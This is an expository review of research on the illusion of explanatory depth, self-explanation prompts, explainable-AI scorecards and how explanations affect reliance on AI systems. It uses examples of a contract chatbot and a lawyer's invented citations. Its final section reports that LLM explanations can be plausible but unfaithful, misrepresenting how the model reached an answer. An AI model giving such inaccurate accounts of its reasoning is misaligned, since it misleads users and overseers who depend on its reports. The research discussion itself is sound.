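Noticing a gap in understanding does not by itself change what a user does. The best-known evidence that people do act differently afterward comes from politics. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain how policies work and found that their views became more moderate. The wording of the request seems to matter. People asked why they support a policy can pick out arguments for what they already believe, but people asked how it would work may discover that they can't explain it. For an AI system, the equivalent would be asking users how it produces its answers rather than why they trust it.

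There is strong reason to doubt the finding that a failed explanation makes people's political views more moderate. *Asking people to explain complex policies does not increase political moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three preregistered close replications, all of which failed. A failed explanation might still change how people rely on an AI system, since a political position is part of how many people see themselves and a view of a contract chatbot presumably is not.

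Meyers and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which failing to explain something did affect people's later opinions. Participants tried to explain how an economic issue worked, such as trade with China, and then learned what most economists or most members of the public thought about it. Those who had failed to explain the issue shifted their views further towards those of economists than those of the public, even though the stated consensus was the same for both groups. The same happened when participants had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off.

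A self-explanation prompt could backfire if feeling ignorant makes people defer to experts and they regard the AI as an expert. Failing to explain the AI could then make them follow it more. The procurement manager might conclude that she does not understand the chatbot and should check its summaries, but she might equally conclude that she understands neither contracts nor computers and that the chatbot is probably more reliable than she is.

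An MIT thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023), found something closer to the opposite. Participants who explained a policy before encountering a persuasive case changed their position less than those who had not explained it, although the researchers had predicted they would change it more. The two results may be compatible, because learning what economists think differs from encountering an attempt at persuasion. Still, at least one study contradicts the assumption that users become more open to correction after failing to explain something.

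### Overestimating one's own work with an AI system

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied the illusion with explainable AI, meaning systems that explain their output, in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, and Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) studied it with medical AI in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. A system's explanations could themselves contribute to the illusion. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) argue that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding of it, though they did not test this.

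People who work with an LLM can also misjudge how well they are doing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises two experiments by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants solved logical reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, people with an LLM to help them scored about three points above the norm for the test, but on average they overestimated their own scores by about four points.

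In many tests without AI, the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. When participants used the LLM, this pattern weakened or disappeared. An employer therefore could not assume that overconfident users were the less capable ones, and giving extra training only to weak performers would miss many who needed it.

These participants misjudged their own results, which is a different mistake from misunderstanding how an LLM works. Somebody could explain perfectly how a chatbot produces text and still think they had caught all of its errors. The matrix has no obvious place for this belief, and explaining the system probably would not correct it. Marking people's answers and showing them the score seems a more direct remedy.

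Part of the trouble may be that people take their confidence from the AI. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was removed, and feedback reduced but did not eliminate it.

Less confidence is not always better for users. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch also cites, those who trusted generative AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities did more to evaluate and steer its output. The survey cannot show cause and effect, but if self-confidence does help people challenge an AI, a prompt that makes them feel ignorant about everything could weaken the checking it was meant to encourage. However, in a study of 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those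 who overestimated themselves tended to rely on the AI too little.

### What lower confidence can do for reliance

The experiments on explanation mostly measure how well people think they understand something. A lower rating after explaining is an improvement only if the first rating was too high, and the rating can also fall too far. Meyers and colleagues similarly point out that when people simply answer twice, the second rating is not necessarily more accurate.

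Even if trying to explain a system lowers a user's confidence to exactly the right level, this might not help her much. Three of the four statements about the chatbot in the procurement manager's first answers were true. Suppose she begins 95% sure of each statement, and trying to explain the system lowers this to 75%. Her confidence now matches her accuracy, but she has no better idea which statement to correct, because she is as sure of the false one, that the chatbot reads the whole contract, as she is of the true ones, such as that she has to upload the file.

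Likewise, trusting all of the chatbot's summaries a little less would not help her tell the wrong ones from the right ones. She needs a true belief about scanned schedules to do that. Her doubts are useful if they lead her to check the five old contracts. If she has no time to test anything, or does not think to, she keeps the same false belief and has a lower opinion of her own understanding.

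## When explaining to oneself improves understanding

Students who explain new material to themselves often understand it better, an effect educational psychologists have studied since the late 1980s. If it also occurs with AI systems, a self-explanation prompt could help the procurement manager correct her false belief about the chatbot instead of just making her less sure of it.

Much of the research goes back to two small studies by the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues. In the first, from 1989, eight college students read part of a physics textbook and then talked through three worked examples, which gave the steps of each solution but often not the reasons for them. The four students who later did best on the chapter's problems got 82% right and had produced an average of 15.3 explanations per example. The other four got 46% right and had produced 2.8.

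Explaining may not have caused the better scores, because students who already understood the physics may have had more to say. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) therefore prompted people to explain. Fourteen American eighth-graders read 101 sentences about the human circulatory system, each on its own sheet, and said aloud what each sentence meant. At 22 points, the experimenter also asked what a part of the system was for. Ten other pupils read the text twice without prompts.

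The prompted pupils' scores rose by 32 percentage points from a test before the reading to one after it, while the other pupils' scores rose by 22. The hardest questions asked about things the text did not state, such as why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve. On these, the prompted pupils gained 22.6 points and the others 12.5.

Chi and colleagues also worked out each pupil's mental model from their drawings and descriptions of where blood flows. Half of the pupils began with a single-loop model, in which blood goes from the heart to the body and back. The correct model has a second loop through the lungs. Eight of the 14 prompted pupils reached the most accurate model, compared with two of the nine unprompted pupils who did not have it already. With groups this small, the difference could be chance (an exact test on these numbers gives a p-value of about .20).

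The prompted pupils also spent longer on the text, an average of 2 hours 5 minutes compared with 1 hour 6 minutes for the others, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra study time.

### How explaining might fill a gap

Chi and colleagues think explaining helps partly because learning materials leave things out. The physics textbook, for example, contained only 50–60% of the rules students needed to solve the problems, so they had to work out the rest. One pupil in the 1994 study read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise and added that it stops the blood on the two sides from mixing. About 30% of the pupils' explanations combined the text with background knowledge in this way, and another 41% combined it with earlier sentences.

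Explaining can also bring a false belief into conflict with the facts. One pupil thought that blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart first, he corrected his model while putting the sentence into his own words. Chi and colleagues suspect that this works best in small steps, because a learner can more easily notice and repair a conflict over one detail.

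They contrast him with a student in another researcher's work who had read about blood clots and learned the correct explanation of how a cut heals without giving up his false one. The student gave the textbook's account of platelets and scabs when asked how a cut heals, but when asked for a theory of his own, he said that the heart stops sending blood to the cut vessel until it heals.

The same could happen with the Mental Model Matrix, which asks for a whole explanation at once. The lawyer with the fake citations might have read somewhere that ChatGPT predicts one word after another, write this under *how the system works*, and still treat its citations as search results. If he had to explain individual answers as he checked them, he would have more chances to notice that the two beliefs conflict.

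Explaining may also make people look for general patterns. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo had people learn to sort eight robots into two types. An obvious rule sorted six correctly, and a subtler rule sorted all eight. Participants who tried to explain why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to find the subtler rule. For an AI user, this would mean going from noticing that the system got one contract wrong to working out a rule for which contracts it gets wrong.

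### What the meta-analyses found

In 2018, Kiran Bisra and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on self-explanation prompts, combining the results of 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a pooled effect of 0.55 standard deviations in favour of people who were prompted or instructed to explain. If scores are normally distributed, the average person in that group scored at about the 71st percentile of the comparison group.

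Self-explanation prompts show a smaller benefit when the comparison group has a useful alternative. The effect size was 0.67 when that group got no additional explanation, 0.35 in the six studies where it was given an explanation, and 0.30 in the seven where it used another study technique.

Prompts that asked people to define or elaborate on a concept had the largest well-supported effect (0.87, from 13 studies). Metacognitive prompts, which asked about people's own planning or performance, had a small effect (0.19) that was not statistically significant. The Psychologist plausibly suggests this is because people who explain their own state of knowledge are not making connections within the material. The matrix's fourth cell, *how the user gets confused*, somewhat resembles a metacognitive prompt, so it may teach users less about the system than the other cells do. But the figure for metacognitive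 prompts comes from only three studies.

Bisra also ran an online experiment with 126 people to compare general prompts, which fit any text, with prompts about the text's specific content. People given general prompts did better on short-answer questions than those given specific prompts or none, but the groups recalled similar amounts. The matrix's headings are also general, since they are the same for every AI system. This result is slight evidence against replacing them with narrower questions, although it comes from people reading short passages.

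*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) uses 26 published experiments to examine how long the benefits last in mathematics, a question Bisra's meta-analysis does not cover. The table gives the pooled effects in standard deviations, with the number of experiments in brackets.

| What the test measured | Same day | One week to one month later |
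|---|---|---|
| Using a procedure | 0.28 (19) | 0.13 (7), not significant |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33 (16) | −0.05 (6), not significant |
| Adapting a procedure to new kinds of problem | 0.46 (9) | 0.32 (6) |

The delayed results come from fewer experiments, so the columns do not follow the same learners over time. Still, there is no sign that prompts improved students' understanding of concepts a week or more later, which is discouraging if a company plans to have its staff complete a self-explanation form only once. Students' improved ability to adapt a procedure lasted better, and that may matter more to a user who has to judge an unfamiliar answer.

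Gains in conceptual understanding were also larger in experiments that gave students support with their explanations. About half of the experiments did so, through either training in how to explain or a structured way to answer, such as filling in blanks or choosing a principle from a list. Bisra found no clear benefit from multiple-choice prompts, but had only two studies of them. The only such support in an empty cell of the matrix is its heading.

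The two meta-analyses agree less on whether explaining is better than reading a good explanation. Bisra's figure of 0.35 favours explaining. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues cite mathematics studies in which students learned about as much either way, and in some of them students struggled to produce correct explanations. Perhaps prompts work better than reading an explanation only when people know enough to produce a reasonable answer. Nothing in the procurement manager's first attempt suggests that she could have worked out the problem with scanned pages by thinking about it.

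### How explaining can create a false rule

Searching for patterns can also mislead people. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments that tested what happens when a pattern has exceptions.

In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each description included a unique colour, a feature suggesting a cold or warm climate, and three irrelevant details. Participants guessed the type, learned the right answer, and then had seven seconds to study the vehicle. During that time, half had to explain aloud why it might be that type, while the other half said whatever they were thinking. They repeated the set until they sorted all ten correctly or had done 15 rounds.

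Participants sorted ten vehicles into two types, Dax and Kez. For some participants, every Dax suited the cold and every Kez the heat. For others, this pattern was wrong for two of the ten vehicles. They could still sort all ten correctly by remembering the colours, but explaining made them slower to do so. After 15 rounds, 52% of those who explained had never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. In later tests, explainers knew more about the climate features and less about the colours.

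The second experiment used people instead of vehicles. The 164 participants learned whether each of ten individuals often or rarely gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted giving either perfectly or with two exceptions. One group explained each person's behaviour while studying, and the other expected to explain it later. Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns were reliable, but it increased errors when the patterns had exceptions. The explainers made more mistakes on the exceptions by the second round and were still doing so in the fifth, even though they saw the right answer every time.

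An AI user could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one of the procurement manager's colleagues, who doesn't know about the problem with scans, checks ten of the chatbot's summaries against the contracts. Suppose also that each scanned schedule changes an important term.

| Type of contract | Number | Summary | Prediction if "long contracts confuse it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with a scanned schedule | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |
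| Long, all typed | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Short, with a scanned schedule | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| Short, all typed | 4 | Right | Right |

The colleague tries to explain each result. Four of the five wrong summaries are of long contracts, so he decides that the chatbot loses track of long documents. The idea is sensible and fits eight of the ten cases. He attributes the one wrong summary of a short contract to bad luck, and supposes that the one long contract summarized correctly was unusually well written. Having an explanation for every case probably makes him more certain of the rule than a plain list of results would.

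The rule works only because the long contracts in his sample usually have scanned schedules. If suppliers start sending long contracts as typed files and short amendments as scans, he will accept wrong summaries of the amendments while carefully checking correct summaries of the long contracts. Someone who had only listed the ten results, with no theory about them, might be more careful with the short contracts.

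More explaining might also have led him to the true cause. In Kon and Lombrozo's *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, online participants studied eight imaginary creatures that ate either flies or crabs. Land creatures ate flies and water creatures ate crabs, with two exceptions. In one version both exceptions were newborns, so people could predict every creature's diet from its habitat and age. A less obvious rule, based on whether the snout pointed up or down, had no exceptions.

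People who tried to explain the diets were more likely to discover the snout rule than people who wrote down their thoughts. The easier rule for newborns did not seem to stop them from looking for it. The evidence for this is weak, however, because explaining had no significant effect among people who saw the version with newborns in the first experiment, and the overall effect in the second was borderline (p = .05).

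For the colleague, the equivalent of the snout rule is that summaries fail when a contract has a scanned schedule, which fits all ten cases. He could find this rule by opening the files and noticing which pages were scans. But some AI errors are irregular and may follow no rule that a user can see. Understanding those errors would be more like the vehicle task, where participants did better by remembering individual cases than by looking for a perfect rule.

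Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions is sometimes sensible. When observations vary a lot, people can give up a useful rule too easily because of a few odd results. A user who stopped trusting a chatbot on a whole subject after one strange answer would be making that mistake. Keeping a rough rule does little harm if the user treats it as rough and still checks some of the cases it marks as safe.

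### Wrong premises, feedback and time

About a quarter of the explanations in Chi's two studies were incorrect. These errors did not seem to hurt the students, as the pattern of results was the same when the researchers left those explanations out. Chi and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation can be useful because it gives the learner a clear claim that a later sentence can contradict.

The benefit of self-explanation depends on the learner later reading something correct. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe three studies in which people learned procedures better by explaining correct information than by explaining their own reasoning before any feedback. In one of the studies, five-year-olds who explained their own answers did no better than children who explained nothing. Many of their answers were wrong, so they spent time justifying mistakes.

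A user who fills in the matrix from memory is in much the same position as those children. The procurement manager believes that the chatbot reads the whole contract, and thinking of reasons for this could make her more convinced. She might reason, for instance, that a program able to summarise 80 pages would be unlikely to miss the last three. The experiment with five-year-olds showed no benefit from this kind of explaining, but it did not show that their wrong beliefs became stronger. The charity experiment comes closer to showing that, because explainers kept applying a false generalisation to the exceptions.

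It also suggests that telling people whether an answer was right may not be enough. Participants always learned how often the person really gave to charity, but nobody told them their explanation was wrong. Likewise, the colleague who blames long contracts could find out about every bad summary and still keep his theory. He would need feedback on the theory itself, or a test that separates length from scanning, such as a short contract with a scanned schedule. Bisra left out studies that combined prompts with feedback, so the pooled effect of 0.55 does not show how much feedback would add.

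Prior knowledge affects what people can gain from explaining. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) found evidence that when people explain a pattern, they use what they already know to judge how widely it applies. This helps someone who knows that a schedule can override the main text of a contract, but it could mislead someone who assumes that chatbots, like people, get tired towards the end of a long document.

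More knowledge does not always make prompts more useful. In one of Rittle-Johnson's experiments, children who first learned what the equals sign means gave better explanations than those who had learned only how to solve the problems. But in a second experiment, where every child learned the concept, adding prompts produced no further benefit. When people are taught the key idea directly, they may sometimes gain little from explaining it to themselves. A company that knows its chatbot skips scanned pages should probably just tell users.

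Explaining also takes time. In a probability-learning experiment that Rittle-Johnson and colleagues cite, students with prompts spent about 75 minutes on the task and those without spent 45. Neither meta-analysis found a significantly smaller benefit when both groups had equal time, so extra study time is unlikely to account for the whole effect. But Bisra's evidence for this is limited, because only five studies reported equal times and most did not report the time difference. The effect was 0.41 in those five studies and 0.72 in the 16 where the people who explained took longer.

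What else an AI user could do with those 30 minutes matters a great deal. The lawyer could look up several citations. In an experiment by Rittle-Johnson's group, self-explanation prompts had only a modest advantage over solving extra problems, and only on some measures. Checking more of an AI's answers seems a reasonable equivalent of solving extra problems, and it also catches actual mistakes.

### What carries over to AI systems

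The circulatory system is in some ways an easy subject for self-explanation. Biologists know how it works, and its workings don't change from year to year. Chi's pupils had a correct text, which they could consult even during the final test. An AI user may have no such text, and an update can make a correct explanation false. There may also be questions about an AI system that nobody can answer, such as why the chatbot left a typed renewal clause out of one summary.

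People may also be wrong about what sort of thing an AI system is. Chi and colleagues distinguish errors about a system's details from category errors, which put the system in the wrong category and which they say are common when people learn about heat and natural selection. Learners who make category errors tend to fit new facts into their misunderstanding, and the researchers did not know whether self-explanation would help. The procurement manager was wrong about a detail, but the lawyer arguably made a category error if he thought ChatGPT was a kind of legal database. When he could not find a citation, he might have explained it as an old case or a typing error in the database.

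Only two of the studies in Bisra's meta-analysis had people learn from a simulation, which is probably more like learning about an AI system by using it than reading a textbook is. The pooled effect was 0.24 and not statistically significant, but the two studies had only 122 participants in total, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

In *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding*, de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt (2007) compared three groups of novices who studied a chess program's moves. One group predicted each move and explained why the program would make it, another only predicted, and the third only watched. Later, the group that had explained the moves checkmated the black king more often than either of the other groups. The group that only predicted did no better than the group that watched.

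This is encouraging because the novices learned something general from a computer program's behaviour without anyone telling them the principles. But the experiment tested how well they played chess themselves. An AI user needs to know when the system will be wrong, and a person could learn a lot of chess from a program without learning its weaknesses. None of the experiments by Chi, Williams, Kon or de Bruin asked people to explain an AI system's answers and then predict which new answers would be wrong, so their results support the matrix only indirectly.

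The school research suggests how to improve the prompt. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues recommend asking learners to explain information they know to be correct and, on more limited evidence, why common mistakes are wrong. The lawyer could look at ten ChatGPT citations that someone has already marked as real or invented and explain how the system could have produced each one. If four of the ten cases did not exist, he would struggle to keep believing that ChatGPT takes its citations from a legal database.

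The choice of examples would matter because people readily settle on a pattern when they explain something to themselves. If all four invented cases were recent, he might conclude that older citations are safe. A better set would include real and invented cases from every period, and the prompt would ask him to name a citation that would prove his explanation wrong. He could then look for one before relying on his rule in court.

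## What users take from explanations supplied by the AI

Someone else would have to collect ten citations and mark each as real or invented before the lawyer could learn from them. Users need material to reason from, and many AI systems supply some as explanations. An image classifier can highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced its classification, and a chatbot will give reasons for almost any answer. Some of these explanations help people work out how a system behaves, while others mainly make them more willing to accept its output.

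### The Explanation Scorecard

In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and two colleagues present the Explanation Scorecard, which ranks supplied explanations on seven levels by how well they support self-explanation. They object to what they call "spoon feeding", the assumption that a system delivers an explanation, the user understands it, and performance improves. The examples in the table apply the levels to the procurement manager's contract chatbot.

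| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | The chatbot highlights the clauses behind its summary. |
| 2. Instances of success | Cases it got right | It shows five contracts that it summarised correctly. |
| 3. Instances of failure | Cases it got wrong | It shows a contract for which it gave a notice period of 30 days instead of 90. |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | It displays a rule: take the notice period from the typed text. |
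| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | It points out that the 90-day period was on a scanned page, which it skips. |
| 6. Exploration | A way to change a case and see what happens | The manager swaps the scanned page for a typed copy, and the summary changes to 90 days. |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system while learning from it | She marks the summary as wrong, and the chatbot starts warning her about scanned pages. |

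Real systems have produced explanations for most of these levels. At Level 1, a text classifier highlighted words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" that led it to assign a medical label. At Level 4, a loan system displayed its rule for a good application, which included an external risk estimate of at least 70. At Level 6, another loan system showed an applicant with an income of $30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been $45,000.

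To see how common each level was, the researchers collected 165 papers on explainable AI and kept 33 that contained real machine-generated explanations. These described 34 systems. Nine systems scored at Level 1, three at Level 2, two at Level 3, six at Level 4, none at Level 5, twelve at Level 6 and two at Level 7. (The paper's conclusion mentions 11 at the top two levels, but its individual scores add up to 14.)

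A system's score is the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it skips the levels below, so the twelve systems at Level 6 are less encouraging than they look. The loan system with the $45,000 threshold could score 6 without showing an applicant a mistake. This rule also partly explains why no system scored 5. One system helped users see why a self-driving car had failed, but it scored 6 because users could also change the driving scenario.

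The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. The first two raters agreed on only about half of the systems, partly because it was unclear what counted as a success or a failure. For instance, a film recommender that reports how many people liked a film has not got anything right or wrong. Discussion raised agreement to 70%. A third rater then joined, the group revised the definitions, and after more discussion all three agreed on everything. Because they revised the definitions while scoring the same papers, their final agreement does not show that new raters would agree. Two image-retrieval systems that let users mark which images belong to a category scored 6 and 7, although the paper describes them in almost identical terms.

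The researchers leave open the more basic question of whether a higher level produces a better mental model. Few developers seem to have collected the evidence to answer it, since only 11 of the original 165 papers reported experiments with people.

### Why examples of failure are useful

The scorecard lists failures above successes because failures can disprove a user's hypothesis. Suppose the procurement manager believes that the chatbot reads the whole contract, when it reads only typed text. The chatbot shows her five contracts that it summarised correctly, none of which has an important term on a scanned page. She can't discover her mistake from these examples because they fit both her belief and the truth. A single wrong summary, shown next to the correct terms, would rule out her belief.

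Successes can also disprove a hypothesis. Her colleague thought that long contracts confused the chatbot, and every correct summary of a long contract is evidence against that. But people who rely too much on a system believe it works in cases where it doesn't, and only failures can contradict this belief. Hoffman et al. add that highlights and successes may encourage unwarranted trust in the system.

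One failure may not lead the user to the right explanation. It would be better to pair the failure with a success that differs in only one respect, such as the same contract with its schedule typed out. Level 6 lets users create such pairs themselves, though they still have to think of the right thing to change. With these pairs, they can explore the error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

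### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

LLMs usually justify their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how this affects reliance. The researchers gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers prepared in advance and attributed to "Theta", a fictional LLM. Half of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants never learned whether they or Theta had been right.

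The last column of the table is an average of the participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

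Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as calibrated reliance requires. Even so, accuracy was only 52.6% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would average 50%. The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, which probably explains why participants given only an answer agreed with more wrong answers than right ones.

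The best design depends on how often the AI is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, and participants had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did, they would have scored about 74% with both explanations and sources and 69% with sources alone. The two designs would produce equal scores if the AI were right about 57% of the time. Adding explanations to an accurate chatbot could therefore help a company's staff make more correct decisions overall but catch fewer of the chatbot's errors. That would be a bad tradeoff for a court filing, where one invented case can lead to a sanction.

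Explanations also made people less curious, which matters for a method that relies on users noticing gaps. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. Seeing an explanation also made them more confident in their own answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the three questions might have differed from the others in some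 other way.

Links to sources probably helped partly because people could use them to check Theta's answers. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may also be more likely to open links, so opening them may not account for the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

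People who see explanations may score higher only because they follow more of the AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was correct for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that they rejected hardly changed (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). The study counted every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, so following more advice from a mostly accurate AI was enough to produce the small gains mentioned earlier.

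Some participants in the car study also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. When the two assessments agreed, participants who saw them rejected 25.0% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among those who didn't. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Agreement was not a sign of accuracy in this study, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its assessments matched. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The procurement manager would make a similar mistake if she asked her chatbot for two summaries and took their agreement as proof that they were correct.

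### Making an answer cheaper to check

Explanations do not always increase overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain by being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal might list the calories in each ingredient, but checking the list is hardly easier than estimating the meal's calories. If people do weigh effort this way, it would be unsurprising that they didn't check the explanations.

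Five experiments with a total of 731 participants tested this idea with mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants could then check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

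In the first experiment, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on the AI in the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in 10-by-10 mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It did not help in 25-by-25 mazes either, although the researchers had expected it to. Perhaps these were not hard enough for the saving in effort to matter.

The second experiment varied the effort needed to use the explanation. Some participants got the path as a list of written directions ("left, left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and an exploratory analysis found no difference between them and people who got no explanation. Because the written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, the extra effort is the most plausible explanation for the difference.

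A third, exploratory experiment made the AI's errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong. In the fourth experiment, participants earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they overrelied less when the reward was larger. The fifth estimated how much money people thought an explanation was worth, which was more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

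These results are good evidence that effort affects overreliance, but a maze is unusually easy to check, since a path is right if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Few explanations can be checked so conclusively, and an easy check helps only if it would reveal the error. Suppose the procurement manager's chatbot gives a notice period of 30 days and links to the clause containing that figure. She can confirm the figure in seconds, but the answer is still wrong because the scanned schedule changes the period to 90 days.

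Users also need a reason to check. The participants in the maze experiments had practised with the AI, received feedback and seen it make mistakes, but the lawyer did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases. He would have expected to gain nothing by looking them up, so he might not have checked even if every citation had a link beside it. Similar expectations may be one reason why so many people in the experiment with Theta ignored links that took one click to open. The argument about effort therefore depends on the user's mental model, because what people expect to gain from checking depends on how often they think the system is wrong.

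The most useful explanation for the lawyer would probably be a link that opens each case at the passage cited, because an invented case would have nothing to open. A paragraph on why the case supports his argument would take longer to check and could sound just as convincing if the case did not exist.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can understand an explanation correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether users notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four explanations of systems that predict the risk of disease:

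- **Feature importance:** a chart of how much each measurement, such as blood glucose, matters to the system overall.
- **Decision surface:** a picture of how the prediction for one person changes as two measurements change.
- **Counterfactual:** a statement of which small change would have altered the prediction.
- **Model architecture:** the structure of the model itself, such as a decision tree.

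For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the feature-importance chart could show that glucose was the most important measurement, but not whether raising a person's insulin would increase their predicted risk, because an importance score does not indicate whether a measurement raises or lowers the prediction.

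Participants found the decision surface easiest to understand, and 85% correctly judged the statement that could be answered from it, compared with 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for model architecture. They did much worse on statements that could not be answered from the explanations. At best, with counterfactuals, only 39% recognised this. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer to four. Even if all those choices were correct, they failed to recognise more than half of the statements that could not be answered.

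Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are more likely to mislead, but their evidence is mixed. People over-interpreted the two easiest explanations more than counterfactuals, but not significantly more than model architecture, which was the hardest to understand. The evidence better supports the simpler conclusion that understanding what an explanation shows does not make people good at noticing what it omits. Participants who did well on statements about what an explanation shows did no better than others on statements about what it leaves out.

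People who read too much into an explanation also tended to be more confident than those who recognised its limits. The difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture but not for the other two. People who are confident in a false conclusion have little reason to look for gaps in their understanding, and a self-explanation prompt might just lead them to write that conclusion down.

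The problem may well be worse outside an experiment, where nobody offers "cannot infer" as an answer. If the chatbot highlights the clauses it used, the procurement manager can correctly conclude that those clauses affected the summary. She might also assume that it read the other pages and found nothing important in them, which the highlights do not show. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly, though they did not test this. For the manager, a note saying "pages 81 to 83 are scans and were not read" would be short and hard to misunderstand. She could also ask herself what she still doesn't know after reading an explanation, and add that to the matrix.

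### An LLM's account of how it reached an answer

A chatbot's explanation can give good reasons for an answer without describing how the system produced it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how well it reflects the model's actual processing). It warns that an unfaithful explanation can hide a system's failures or give people unwarranted confidence in its output.

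The manager might ask her chatbot why it gave a notice period of 30 days, and it might reply that it had compared the main text with the schedules and found no conflict. A person could plausibly have done the job that way, but the chatbot had skipped the only relevant schedule. If she copied the reply into *how the system works*, she would replace a vague belief with a detailed but false one.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this problem comes from how LLMs work. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier answer, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, without looking up a record of the calculations that produced the answer. If the model has no access to those calculations, its explanation cannot report them, however convincing it sounds.

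Sarkar's argument is strongest for explanations that a user requests after the model has answered. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer can depend on that text. But the reasoning may still omit things that influenced the answer, so a user cannot assume it is complete. Sarkar also mentions a study in which LLMs identified the words that had influenced their output about as well as a standard technical method did. The "cannot" in the paper's title therefore overstates the evidence, although the paper cites several other studies in which models misrepresented the reasons for their answers.

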